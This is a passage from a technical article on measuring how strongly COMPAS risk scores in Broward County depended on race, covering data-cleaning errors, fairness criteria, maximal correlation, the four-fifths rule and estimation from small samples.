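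Bao and colleagues object to any threshold because "high risk" seldom means that a new arrest is likely. In Kentucky, only 26% of people with the highest scores on a different tool were arrested again. The rate is higher for COMPAS in Broward County, but nearly half of those who scored 5 or more still had no new arrest, once the error described below is corrected. Using deciles avoids choosing a threshold, but the maker assigns deciles by comparing raw scores with a local population, so an 8 in one county need not represent the same risk as an 8 in another.

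### Race: which categories, and who recorded them

ProPublica took its racial categories from the Sheriff's Office: Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Other. Many researchers keep only the first two or compare Black defendants with everyone else. ProPublica's counts for the 7,214-person file show how much this matters:

| | People | Scored 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,696 | 59% |
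| White | 2,454 | 35% |
| All others | 1,064 | 27% |

With these three groups and a yes/no flag at 5, ρ is 0.27. Merging white defendants with all others lowers it to 0.26. Dropping the others and comparing only Black and white defendants lowers it to 0.24, because this removes the group with the lowest scores. Unlike merging categories, dropping people can also raise ρ, because it changes the population. In the earlier example of 90 people in three groups, removing group 2 raises ρ from 0.40 to 0.47.

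Very small categories can inflate ρ by chance. In ProPublica's regression on the 6,172 people, the standard error is about seven times as large for Asian defendants as for Black defendants, and about eleven times as large for Native American defendants, mostly because both groups are so small. If a category has ten members in a file of 6,000, and all ten happen to land in a decile that holds a tenth of the people, ρ will be at least 0.12, about half the Black–white figure. An auditor who works with deciles should therefore merge the smallest categories into Other, or report ρ with and without them.

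Pooling racial groups can hide differences in how the score relates to other variables, as well as differences in how high it is. Quan and colleagues mapped which variables remain related once the others are known. The general score was directly linked to reoffending among Black defendants but not among white or Hispanic defendants, and a map of the three groups together showed only an indirect link.

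It is unclear from the datasheet whether defendants reported their own race. Slides by Bao and colleagues, which discuss pretrial data in general, describe race as observed rather than self-reported. Their paper cites a study in which officers' racial designations were inconsistent for everyone except people designated Black. In the same paper, they object that the COMPAS categories treat Hispanic as a race rather than an ethnicity and omit Pacific Islanders.

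If recording errors are unrelated to the score, recorded race is a noisy copy of actual race, and by the data-processing inequality the audit understates the dependence. But if a person's neighborhood or record influences an officer's guess of their race, and may also affect the score, the audit could understate or overstate the dependence. Recorded race may even be the better attribute where the concern is how officials treat people they see as Black.

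Age also needs a correction if it is the sensitive attribute. According to Barenstein, ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016 instead of at the screening. The recorded ages are therefore at least a year too high for almost everyone, and the auditor should recompute them from the dates of birth.

### What counts as reoffending, and the two-year error

In its research, COMPAS's maker defined recidivism as an arrest with fingerprinting and a criminal charge. ProPublica interpreted this as a new offense that led to a jail booking, and took the two-year limit from the maker's guide. Without the limit, 220 more people in the 7,214-person file would count as reoffenders. Counting only violent offenses gives a much lower rate, about 11%. The smaller violence file that ProPublica published is unsuitable for this count because it leaves out people who committed only non-violent offenses instead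 of counting them as not violent.

Barenstein corrects which people are included in ProPublica's two-year files. ProPublica kept people if they had two years out of custody or a new arrest within two years. Since its records stopped on April 1, 2016, it could not have followed anyone screened after April 1, 2014 for the full period. The rule removed the people in this late group who had no new arrest but kept the 998 who did, so everyone in the files who was screened after that date is a reoffender.

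The remedy is to drop everyone screened after April 1, 2014, which leaves 6,216 people and lowers the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. As a check, Barenstein applied survival analysis, which accounts for people with shorter follow-up, to the 10,331 people left after the first trimming and estimated a two-year rate of 34%. The 6,172-person file comes from the same data and has the same fault.

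| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Reoffended, among scores of 5 or more | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Reoffended, among low scores | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

The false positive rate cannot change, since it involves only people who did not reoffend and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate barely changes because 62% of the surplus reoffenders scored 5 or more, compared with 63% of the remaining reoffenders. The middle rows include both reoffenders and non-reoffenders, so they change when the proportion of reoffenders changes.

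ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The figures that support Northpointe's defense change more. Among people who scored 5 or more, the gap between Black and white reoffending rates grows from about 4 points to 6, which weakens the claim of sufficiency a little but doesn't overturn it. The gap in false positives that the base rates would account for rises only from 17 points in the earlier calculation to 18. Northpointe and the criminologists who defended the scores both used the faulty file without noticing the error.

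### The case against COMPAS as a benchmark

Researchers who propose a new fairness method commonly train models on ProPublica's file and show that their method outperforms others. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) calls COMPAS one of the three most common datasets in the field. Bao and colleagues want researchers to stop using the data to compare methods, because they think such a ranking shows little about criminal justice and readers may mistake it for a finding about courts.

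Their main complaint is that a new arrest is a poor stand-in for a new crime, since it also depends on where police patrol and whom they stop. Even arrest rates for violent crime, which some researchers have treated as unbiased, vary with the offender's race. Past arrests have the same problem, so policing affects both the record used to make the prediction and the outcome being predicted.

Custody also affects the outcome, because a person in jail has little opportunity to be arrested again. Judges decide whom to hold partly on grounds that the data don't record. Subtracting jail time, as ProPublica did for people with no new arrest, does not show what detained people would have done if released. The score itself may also influence the outcome. Barenstein cites work by the economist Bo Cowgill, who found in the Broward data that bail decisions change at the boundaries between risk levels,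 and that longer detention affects later offending.

Bao and colleagues also consider two years too long for a pretrial tool, because a new arrest after the case has closed should lead to a new assessment. This objection seems weaker, because the tool's maker says the general score predicts offenses over two years. A better question is whether the county should have used that score before trial.

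The file comes from one county, Broward, with its own laws, police and record-keeping, and according to the datasheet it contains only local charges. Someone who left Broward and committed a crime elsewhere therefore appears not to have reoffended. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) concludes that a model's true fairness may differ considerably from what such data show, especially if the gap between what researchers want to measure and what they observe is wider for some groups than for others.

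Results from models trained on the file can also be unstable. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* reports that individual models had very different error rates by group, and that averaging many models reduced the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8 and 3 points. Some of the unfairness reported in earlier experiments may therefore come from which model the researchers happened to pick. This criticism does not apply to the COMPAS scores themselves, because the county issued them once and they do not change between runs.

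The usual reply is that there is little else to use. ProPublica's file links real scores from a tool in use to names, races and later arrests. According to the datasheet, no other recent dataset offered this when ProPublica made the file. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticisms but uses COMPAS anyway, so that readers can compare its method with an earlier one on the same data, and presents the results only as a technical comparison. As late as October 2025, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) used the file as a case study.

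Other data could supplement the COMPAS data. In *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, Jabri (2019) assembled pretrial cases from the same county for 2013 to 2016, with neighborhood information. Adding this information hardly improved prediction but widened the racial gaps in scores and false positives. Bao and colleagues suggest using simulated data when a paper only needs to test a method, and partnering with criminal justice researchers when it is about courts.

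Comparability is a reasonable defense for a methods paper, but it doesn't make the paper's results true of Broward County. An audit of the scores is easier to defend, because Bao and colleagues criticize papers that use the file to promote a method and exempt studies of what is in a particular dataset. Measuring how strongly Broward's scores depended on race falls under that exemption, provided the auditor doesn't extend the result to other counties.

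### Which faults affect which measures

The problem with arrest data affects separation and sufficiency but not independence. In an invented example, two groups of 100 people each include 50 who reoffend. In both groups, a tool flags 40 of these 50 and 10 of the other 50, so it satisfies all three criteria. Now suppose police arrest 80% of reoffenders in the first group and 60% in the second, whether or not the tool flagged them, and arrest nobody else.

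| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50% | 50% |
| New arrest, among flagged people | 64% | 48% |
| Flagged, among people with no new arrest | 30% | 37% |

The tool still treats the groups identically, and the dependence between flag and group is still exactly zero. But when reoffending is measured by arrests, the tool now fails both separation and sufficiency. The group that police watch less closely appears to have more false positives, because more of its flagged reoffenders are not caught. If police in Broward County were more likely to catch Black reoffenders, and nothing else distorted the data, the gap in false positives that ProPublica reported would understate the true gap.

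No general bound covers this kind of error. The data-processing inequality would apply if arrests were a noisy copy of offending with the same noise for everyone, but here the noise depends on race. Wrong matches between names and criminal records are also outcome problems. The scores and racial categories both come from the Sheriff's Office, so a wrong match mostly corrupts a person's criminal record and later arrests.

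How officers recorded race, how the auditor grouped it, where the threshold lies and who is in the file can all distort the measured relation between score and race. Errors in the outcome data can affect who is in the file. Barenstein's 998 surplus reoffenders scored higher than other people in the file, so removing them also changes the score–race table. The change is small, with φ between Black and white defendants rising from 0.235 to 0.243 when the threshold is 5. An auditor who starts from the 11,757 people scored before trial avoids this problem and needs the corrected two-year file only for separation and sufficiency.

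## Measuring the dependence between score and race, step by step

ProPublica's methodology article gives enough counts to calculate by hand how strongly high and low COMPAS scores depend on race. A second table, from Responsibly's documentation page, covers all ten scores and shows how much the split into high and low hides. Neither source gives φ or ρ, so every COMPAS coefficient here is calculated from their counts.

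### High and low scores

ProPublica's 7,214-person file contains these counts for Black and white defendants, with scores of 5 or more as high:

| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 |

ProPublica's published counts cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, and the error rates calculated from them match those printed beside them. For example, 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend scored high, or 44.85%.

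Independence ignores the outcome, so the first step is to add the two rows for each race. Among Black defendants, 2,174 scored high and 1,522 low. Among white defendants, 854 scored high and 1,600 low. The formula for φ then gives

φ = (2,174 × 1,600 − 1,522 × 854) / √(3,696 × 2,454 × 3,028 × 3,122) = 0.235.

Both variables are yes/no, so this is also the maximal correlation. Its square is 0.055, so whether someone scored high or low accounts for 5.5% of the variance in race.

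Measuring separation requires doing the same calculation twice, once among people who did not reoffend and once among those who did. For sufficiency, the calculation compares race with reoffending, instead of with the score, among people in the same score group. Among people with high scores, 1,369 Black defendants reoffended and 805 did not, while 505 white defendants reoffended and 349 did not, which gives a φ of 0.036. The same steps apply to the counts ProPublica also published for COMPAS's separate violence score, which cover 3,178 Black and 2,265 white defendants.

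| Criterion | What φ relates | Among | General score | Violence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Score and race | Everyone | 0.235 | 0.223 |
| Separation | Score and race | People who did not reoffend | 0.223 | 0.213 |
| Separation | Score and race | People who reoffended | 0.196 | 0.226 |
| Sufficiency | Outcome and race | High scores | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| Sufficiency | Outcome and race | Low scores | 0.066 | 0.036 |

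In every row, Black defendants either score high more often or reoffend more often at the same score level. For the violence score, only a new violent offense counts as reoffending. Unlike ProPublica's smaller violence file, these counts include many people whose new offenses were non-violent, recorded as not having reoffended. Only 649 Black and white defendants had a new violent offense, compared with 2,867 reoffenders in the general column, so the 0.226 among violent reoffenders is less certain than the 0.196 beside it.

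φ puts both sides of the 2016 dispute on one scale. For the general score, it is about 0.2 in the separation rows, which bear on ProPublica's complaint, and 0.04 to 0.07 in the sufficiency rows, which bear on Northpointe's defense. By this measure, COMPAS violates separation three to six times as strongly as sufficiency.

That comparison makes Northpointe's case look somewhat stronger than it is, because the outcome depends only weakly on race. In this file, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, which gives a φ of 0.118. A tool that scored people by coin toss would satisfy separation because its scores would be unrelated to race, and its φ for sufficiency would be 0.118 among both high and low scores. The sufficiency figures for COMPAS are therefore better compared with 0.118 than with 1. Among low scores, more than half of the original association between race and reoffending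 remains. For separation, the starting φ between score and race is 0.235, and holding the outcome fixed barely lowers it, so recorded reoffending explains little of the difference in scores between Black and white defendants.

The extra reoffenders that Barenstein found in ProPublica's file change some of these figures. The value for people who did not reoffend stays exactly 0.223. With Barenstein's corrected percentages, φ is about 0.20 among reoffenders and 0.05 to 0.06 in both sufficiency rows. The outcome's own φ rises to about 0.13. The score's dependence on race is still larger among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders than in either sufficiency row.

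### Why a calibrated score depends on race more than reoffending does

The score's dependence on race is 0.235, twice that of reoffending, 0.118. This difference alone is not damning, because even a score that satisfied sufficiency perfectly would depend on race more strongly than reoffending does, unless its predictions were perfect.

The reason is the data-processing inequality. Under sufficiency, someone who knows a person's score learns nothing more about that person's chance of reoffending from their race. As far as race is concerned, the outcome is then a noisy copy of the score, and a noisy copy cannot depend on race more than the original. In terms of ρ, the stronger form of the inequality, which *On the maximal correlation of some stochastic processes* also proves, is here

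ρ(race; outcome) ≤ ρ(race; score) × ρ(score; outcome).

The last factor is below 1 for any imperfect tool, so ρ(race; score) must be larger than ρ(race; outcome). When the score is yes/no, the two sides are equal, as with classifier Q, which satisfied sufficiency for the blue and green groups. There, φ is 0.26 between group and Q's flag and 0.59 between the flag and reoffending. Their product is 0.15, which matches the φ between group and reoffending.

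For COMPAS, the φ between a high score and reoffending is 0.301 for Black and white defendants taken together. The φ between race and reoffending is 0.118, so to satisfy sufficiency exactly, a high score with that predictive strength would need a φ of 0.118 / 0.301 = 0.39 with race. The percentages show why it has to be so large. Of the defendants with high scores, 62% reoffended, compared with 32% of those with low scores, a difference of 30 points. The two races' reoffending rates differ by 12 points. If defendants in the same score category reoffend at the same rate regardless of race, only a difference in how often each race scores high can produce those 12 points, and that difference must be 12 / 0.30 = 40 points.

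Separation instead allows the flag to depend on race only through the outcome, so φ between flag and race must be 0.118 × 0.301 = 0.036. The following table shows what each criterion would require if the recorded outcomes, the share of people who score high and the overall association between score and reoffending were held fixed.

| | Black defendants scoring high | White defendants scoring high | φ with race |
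|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 49% | 49% | 0 |
| Separation | 51% | 47% | 0.036 |
| COMPAS as recorded | 59% | 35% | 0.235 |
| Sufficiency | 65% | 25% | 0.393 |

The dependence between score and race in COMPAS falls between the level required by separation, ProPublica's criterion, and the higher level required by sufficiency, Northpointe's. Too many Black defendants therefore score high under separation, but too few do under sufficiency, since Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants with the same score level. Barenstein's correction raises the level required by sufficiency further, to roughly 0.45.

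The value 0.393 is not a suitable target for a fair tool, because it depends on arrest records and on weak prediction. If police were more likely to catch Black reoffenders, the requirement based on true offending would be lower. The two requirements also get closer as the flag becomes more accurate, and with perfect prediction both equal 0.118. With ten scores instead of two, the inequality gives only a minimum, so a calibrated decile score could depend on race more than the formula requires.

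### All ten scores

The filtered file of 6,172 people has 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants. Responsibly's page gives the counts for each group at each score, and the last two columns are calculated from those counts.

| Score | Black | White | Share Black | Principal function g1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365 | 605 | 38% | −1.58 |
| 2 | 346 | 321 | 52% | −0.58 |
| 3 | 298 | 238 | 56% | −0.32 |
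| 4 | 337 | 243 | 58% | −0.14 |
| 5 | 323 | 200 | 62% | 0.11 |
| 6 | 318 | 160 | 67% | 0.45 |
| 7 | 343 | 113 | 75% | 1.06 |
| 8 | 301 | 96 | 76% | 1.10 |
| 9 | 317 | 77 | 80% | 1.43 |
| 10 | 227 | 50 | 82% | 1.53 |

With only two racial groups, the formula from Anantharam and colleagues is enough. It amounts to measuring how much the share of Black defendants varies from score to score:

1. Subtract the overall share of Black defendants, 0.602, from the share at each score. At a score of 1 the difference is 0.376 − 0.602 = −0.225.
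2. Square the differences and average them over all 5,278 people, which gives 0.0202.
3. Divide by 0.602 × 0.398, the variance of a yes/no variable with that share. The result is λ1 = 0.084.
4. Take the square root, which gives ρ = 0.290.

To find g1, divide each difference from the first step by ρ and by the square root of 0.602 × 0.398.

The same people give lower values when an auditor merges scores:

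| Form of the score | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten scores, best coding | ρ | 0.290 |
| Ten scores, numbered 1 to 10 | Pearson correlation | 0.283 |
| Low, medium and high | ρ | 0.253 |
| Below 5, and 5 or more | φ | 0.240 |

ProPublica's cut loses about a sixth of the dependence because it reduces the ten scores to two classes, not because its threshold is a bad one. The best threshold, at 6, gives 0.241, and since g1 rises steadily with the score, no other way of sorting the scores into two classes does better.

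The Pearson correlation between decile score and race is 0.283, which is 97% of the maximal correlation ρ, and part of the small difference comes from fitting the coding to this sample. An auditor who had used only the Pearson correlation would have reached the same conclusion. Searching over all codings also rules out a stronger relation of another shape in this table, such as one race being concentrated at both ends of the scale.

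The principal function, g1, is more informative than the coefficient. It rises at every step, so a higher score always goes with a larger share of Black defendants, but the steps are very uneven. The largest is from 1 to 2, where g1 rises by a full unit. It changes slowly between 2 and 5, and the racial makeup at those scores is fairly close to that of the whole file. It jumps again between 6 and 7, then barely changes between 7 and 8.

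Most of the dependence therefore comes from the two ends of the scale. A score of 1 contributes 46% of λ1, scores from 7 to 10 contribute another 46%, and scores from 2 to 6 contribute only 8%. About 29% of white defendants scored 1, compared with 11% of Black defendants. The label "low" groups defendants who scored 1 with those who scored 4, whose racial makeup is close to average, so someone who sees only the label learns less about race than someone who sees the score.

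Even the full score predicts an individual's race poorly, though a dependence of 0.290 can coexist with large differences between groups. Guessing "Black" for everybody would be right 60.2% of the time. The best rule based on the ten scores, which guesses "white" for people who scored 1 and "Black" for everyone else, is right 64.7% of the time. The best rule based only on whether the score is high or low is right 61.3% of the time.

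### All six racial categories

Responsibly's table also includes 509 Hispanic, 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants and 343 recorded as Other. A singular value decomposition of the full six-by-ten table gives λ1 = 0.108 and λ2 = 0.003 as the two largest components, so ρ is 0.33 and the second correlation is about 0.06.

The rise from 0.29 to 0.33 comes mainly from Hispanic defendants and those recorded as Other, who score even lower than white defendants. The average score is 5.3 for Black defendants, 3.6 for white, 3.4 for Hispanic and 2.9 for Other. The first principal function puts the categories in nearly the same order:

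| Category | People | f1 |
|---|---|---|
| Native American | 11 | 2.14 |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.94 |
| White | 2,103 | −0.84 |
| Hispanic | 509 | −1.12 |
| Other | 343 | −1.76 |
| Asian | 31 | −1.92 |

The values at the top and near the bottom of the scale belong to very small groups, so an auditor should not read much into the 2.14 for the eleven Native American defendants. Moving them and the 31 Asian defendants into Other lowers the overall ρ only from 0.328 to 0.324.

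The second component contrasts white defendants with the four smaller categories. It is weak evidence about COMPAS, because the 42 Asian and Native American defendants account for nearly half the variance of its group coding, and chance alone would produce a component of about this size in a table like this one. The first component makes up 94% of the total, so a single ordering of the groups from lower to higher scores describes the relation between race and score almost completely.

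### From a gap in percentages to φ

Most fairness reports give the difference between two groups' flagging rates, often called the parity gap. For a yes/no output and two groups, it converts directly into φ:

φ = gap × √[ s(1 − s) / (p(1 − p)) ],

where s is one group's share of all the people and p is the share of all people flagged. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. The covariance between group and flag is s(1 − s) times the gap, and the two standard deviations are √[s(1 − s)] and √[p(1 − p)].

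Among the Black and white defendants in the 7,214-person file, 60% are Black and 49% score high. The square root is then 0.98, so the gap of 24 points becomes a φ of 0.235. The near-equality is a coincidence of this file, in which both shares happen to be close to a half. Moving the threshold in the filtered file breaks it:

| Flag scores of at least | Black flagged | White flagged | Gap in points | Ratio of the rates | φ |
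|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 71% | 17 | 1.2 | 0.218 |
| 5 | 58% | 33% | 25 | 1.7 | 0.240 |
| 8 | 27% | 11% | 16 | 2.5 | 0.195 |
| 10 | 7% | 2% | 5 | 3.0 | 0.105 |

At a threshold of 10, φ is twice the gap, because very few people are flagged and p(1 − p) is small. The worst threshold also depends on whether we use the ratio or φ. As the threshold rises from 5 to 10, Black defendants go from 1.7 times to three times as likely as white defendants to be flagged, while φ falls by more than half. These results are consistent because the ratio compares the two groups' chances of being flagged, whereas φ measures how strongly flags and race are associated across the whole population, most of whom go unflagged.

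Group size affects φ even more. If the gap is still 24 points and 49% of people are flagged, but the group with the higher rate makes up only 5% of the population, φ is about 0.10. If the two groups instead keep their actual rates of 59% and 35%, the overall share flagged falls to 36% and φ is 0.11, less than half the Broward figure.

In the Broward data, for example, people recorded as Other make up 5.6% of the filtered file, and 20% of them score 5 or more, compared with 46% of everyone else. That 26-point gap is slightly larger than the one between Black and white defendants, yet φ is 0.12, half the Black–white value.

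φ cannot be large for a small enough group, whatever the tool does. If a tool flags 49% of people overall and every member of a group that makes up 5% of the population, the φ between flag and membership is 0.23, slightly below the figure for COMPAS. An auditor using φ alone would therefore rate flagging everyone in a small minority as milder than the difference between Black and white defendants in Broward County. φ and ρ are suitable for comparing tools on the same people, but the group's own flagging rate is a better measure of how a tool treats a small group.

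### The missing pass mark and the four-fifths rule

No value of ρ is accepted as the threshold for failing an audit. Only 0 and 1 have fixed meanings in the theory. Hsu, Salamatian and Calmon (2018), in *Deep Orthogonal Representations*, apply principal inertia components to the COMPAS data but propose no limit. Statisticians often use the psychologist Jacob Cohen's labels for correlations: 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. By that convention, COMPAS's dependence on race is close to medium. Cohen meant the labels as rough guidance for planning and reading behavioral research, and they have no bearing on how much racial dependence a court or an employer should tolerate.

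The four-fifths rule is the closest thing to a pass mark in US practice, and it is the source of Yuan and Wang's limit of 0.2. The rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion. Enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest rate of any group.

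To apply the four-fifths rule to COMPAS by analogy, an auditor has to decide what counts as being selected. The favorable result is a low score, which 41% of Black and 65% of white defendants received. The ratio of these rates is 0.63, below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Responsibly's output instead labels the share of people who score above 4 an "acceptance rate" and reports a ratio of 1.74 for Black against white defendants. Applying the four-fifths rule to that number would wrongly suggest that COMPAS favored Black defendants.

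A tool that predicted the recorded outcomes perfectly would barely pass. It would give low scores to the 49% of Black and 61% of white defendants who did not reoffend, a ratio of 0.801.

No single value of φ corresponds to the four-fifths rule. The following pairs of selection rates all sit exactly on the 80% line, for two groups of equal size:

| Rate for the favored group | Rate for the other group | φ |
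|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.23 |

A fixed limit on φ would therefore be much stricter than the four-fifths rule in some settings and much looser in others. With a limit of 0.10, an employer who hired 10% of one group and 5% of the other would pass, though the second group's rate is only half the first's. An employer who hired 90% and 80% would fail, although the ratio of 0.89 satisfies the four-fifths rule. Unequal group sizes add to the mismatch because they affect φ but not the ratio. With COMPAS's group sizes and the actual rate of low scores among white defendants, a ratio of 0.80 corresponds to a φ of about 0.13.

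The rule's legal status is now in doubt. The chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, asked the Justice Department whether the commission's approach to unequal outcomes was constitutional. In an opinion dated June 9, the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the approach, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. In its press release, the department objected that employers could be liable for unequal hiring and promotion results whatever their likely intent, which it said pressured them to discriminate by race. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to the guidelines from its regulations.

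The opinion does not settle the law for private employers. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that it lacks the force of law and that employers can still face liability for disparate impact, meaning unequal results without proof of intent. The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the EEOC expected other agencies to remain free to interpret the guidelines. In any case, the guidelines concern employment and never set a limit for risk scores in criminal courts.

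## Estimating the measure from limited or continuous data

Among the 5,278 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's filtered file, ρ between decile score and race is 0.290. For conclusions about other defendants, such as those the county scores next year, that figure is only an estimate. Estimates of maximal correlation tend to be too high because the coding that maximizes correlation in a sample also fits chance patterns in it. The error is small with ten scores and thousands of people, but it grows as the sample shrinks or the table gets finer. For a continuous score, where almost everyone has a different value, the plain calculation gives 1 regardless of the data.

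### How much dependence chance alone produces

Even if a tool's scores are unrelated to race, the share of Black defendants in a sample will differ a little from score to score, and these differences push the estimate of ρ above zero. For unrelated variables, chi-squared averages about (rows − 1) × (columns − 1), its degrees of freedom, which is 9 for two groups and ten scores. With two groups, λ1 equals chi-squared/n, so its expected value by chance is about 9/n. For 5,278 people this is 0.0017, or a ρ of about 0.04. For 200 people it is 0.045, or a ρ of about 0.21.

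| People | Typical ρ if the true value is 0 | Value that chance exceeds one time in twenty | Typical ρ if the true value is 0.287 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 5,278 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

The last column uses a rule from a developers' discussion on GitHub about the R package effectsize. Under this rule, the squared coefficient exceeds its true value on average by the degrees of freedom divided by n. Subtracting 0.0017 from the Broward λ1 of 0.084 lowers ρ only from 0.290 to 0.287. The correction matters much more with 200 people, because about one audit in twenty of a tool that ignored race would then give a ρ of 0.29, the value for COMPAS.

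Cramér's V equals ρ when there are two groups, so research on bias in estimating V applies here too. In *A bias-correction for Cramér’s and Tschuprow’s*, Bergsma (2013) warns that the usual estimate can be far off in finite samples and proposes a simple correction. In simulations, the corrected estimate did about as well as the usual one on 2 × 2 tables and better on larger tables, especially large tables with few people.

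With more than two groups, the excess spreads over several components, and the simple subtraction works only for their sum. The chance level also rises with the size of the table. If an auditor divides the six racial categories by sex and five age bands, the table has 60 rows, and chance alone gives a ρ of roughly 0.13, even with 6,172 people.

### Small groups and unique scores

A few people can also determine the result, as in the earlier example of a racial category with a single member. Suppose 1,000 people are divided into groups of 600, 397 and 3, and only the three people in the smallest group scored 10. Then ρ = 1, even if race and score are unrelated among the other 997. In that case, merging the three people into the group of 397 would lower ρ to 0.07. Without merging, ρ would still be at least 0.87 if one person from another group had also scored 10.

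Scores with many distinct values have the same problem more severely. With two groups and c distinct scores, the expected λ1 for unrelated data is (c − 1)/(n − 1). When everyone has a different score, c equals n and λ1 is 1. *Detection and Enforcement of Non-Linear Correlations for Fair and Robust Machine Learning* (Giuliani, 2025) describes the same problem for two continuous variables. If f can take any value at each data point, it can map each person's first value to that person's second value. With g as the identity function, the correlation is then 1, even if the second variable was generated at random.

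### Merging, shuffling, resampling and holding out

The simplest remedy for small cells is to merge them, though merging can hide real dependence. A common rule for the chi-squared test is that every cell should have an expected count of at least 5. The eleven Native American defendants in the filtered file, spread over ten scores, give expected counts of about 1. The auditor should choose the merged categories before calculating ρ, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the grouping that gives the preferred answer.

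A permutation test shows whether chance could explain the result:

1. Calculate ρ from the data.
2. Shuffle the race column at random and leave the scores in place. Every category and every score keeps its total, but any relation between them disappears.
3. Calculate ρ from the shuffled data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 9,999.
5. Count the shuffles with a ρ at least as high as the original, add 1, and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value, the probability of a ρ this high if score and race were unrelated.

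The average ρ over the shuffles also gives the chance level for that table, however many groups it has. For the Broward table it would be about 0.04, so 0.290 is far above what shuffling produces. To test separation, the auditor shuffles race separately within reoffenders and within non-reoffenders.

With only 200 people, the test would detect dependence as strong as Broward's about four times in five. But it would still give a tiny p-value for a finding that concerns only the three people who scored 10, because almost no shuffle would put those three together again.

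The auditor can estimate a margin of error with the bootstrap, by drawing n people from the file with replacement, calculating ρ, and repeating this a few thousand times. The usual interval is the middle 95% of the results, but for ρ it is too high. The original λ1 is already about 9/n too large, and each resample adds about another 9/n, so the auditor should subtract 18/n from every resampled λ1 before taking the square root. For Broward, the standard large-sample formula gives a standard error of 0.013, which puts ρ between about 0.26 and 0.31. Uncorrected bootstrap intervals for ρ almost never include 0, so they cannot replace the permutation test.

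The most general remedy is a held-out sample. The auditor finds the best codings using half of the people, then calculates the ordinary correlation between those codings in the other half. The held-out correlation averages 0 if score and race are unrelated. If they are related, it tends to be somewhat too low, because codings fitted to a limited sample are not quite the best ones. For a true ρ of 0.287 and 200 people split in half, the fitted half would give about 0.4 and the held-out half about 0.2. With Broward's 5,278 people, the two values would be about 0.29 and 0.28.

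### What theory guarantees about sample size

Makur and colleagues proved a limit on the error that holds for every possible table. Their theorem assumes that the auditor knows the true margins and that every category contains at least a share p0 of the population. The probability that the estimates of the first k correlations are off by a total of δ or more is then at most

exp(1/4 − n p0² δ² / (8k)).

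Among Black and white defendants in Broward, the smallest category is a score of 10, which 5.2% of them received. To guarantee an error in ρ below 0.1 with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 940,000 people. With the actual 5,278, its upper bound on the probability of a larger error is above 1, so it provides no guarantee at this sample size.

The standard error of 0.013 shows that the estimate is far more precise than the theorem guarantees. The guarantee is loose because it has to hold in the worst case, where the dependence lies in the rarest combinations of categories. The theorem is more useful as a guide to how the required sample grows. Halving either the error or the share of the smallest category quadruples the number of people needed. Estimating twice as many correlations to the same total error doubles it.

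The principal functions are harder to estimate. A small change in the data can greatly alter an individual function, so Makur and colleagues measure how much of the dependence the estimated functions capture together, rather than how close each one is to the true function. With this measure, the number of people needed for their guarantee grows with the square of k.

### Alternating averages

An auditor who has exact ages or raw scores can sort them into bins and use a table. But as Giuliani points out, changing the number of bins or their boundaries can shift the result unpredictably, which makes manipulation possible. Tables also become too large when there are many attributes, since twenty yes/no attributes give more than a million possible rows. Other methods avoid the table and allow only certain codings.

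The oldest of them is the 1985 algorithm of Leo Breiman and Jerome Friedman, alternating conditional expectations (ACE):

1. Give every score a number, such as the score itself, and rescale the numbers to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Give every value of the attribute the average of those numbers among the people who have that value, and rescale.
3. Give every score the average of the attribute's new numbers among the people with that score, and rescale.
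4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the correlation stops rising.

For a table, this is a standard way to calculate the first singular vectors. In the earlier example with three groups and correlations of 0.4 and 0.2, each round multiplies the first pattern by 0.16 and the second by 0.04 before rescaling, so the second shrinks by a factor of four relative to the first. Convergence is slow when the first two correlations are almost equal. The result can also be wrong if the starting point is unlucky, since someone who began with the second pattern's own coding (0.71, −1.41, 0.71) would stay there and get 0.2 instead of 0.4.

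When ages are recorded exactly, hardly anyone shares a value, so the auditor has to average over people of similar age. The estimated correlation depends on the width of the age range used, and is 1 if the range contains one person and 0 if it contains everyone. With many attributes, people have few close neighbours to average over, and Hsu and colleagues consider the method impractical for large datasets with many attributes. The method also finds only the first pair of functions.

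### Kernel density estimates

Jérémie Mary, Clément Calauzènes and Noureddine El Karoui proposed a different approach in 2019, for cases where the sensitive attribute is continuous:

1. Place a small smooth bump over each person's position in the plane of age and score, and average the bumps to get an estimated joint density.
2. Evaluate the density on a grid, which gives a fine table of proportions.
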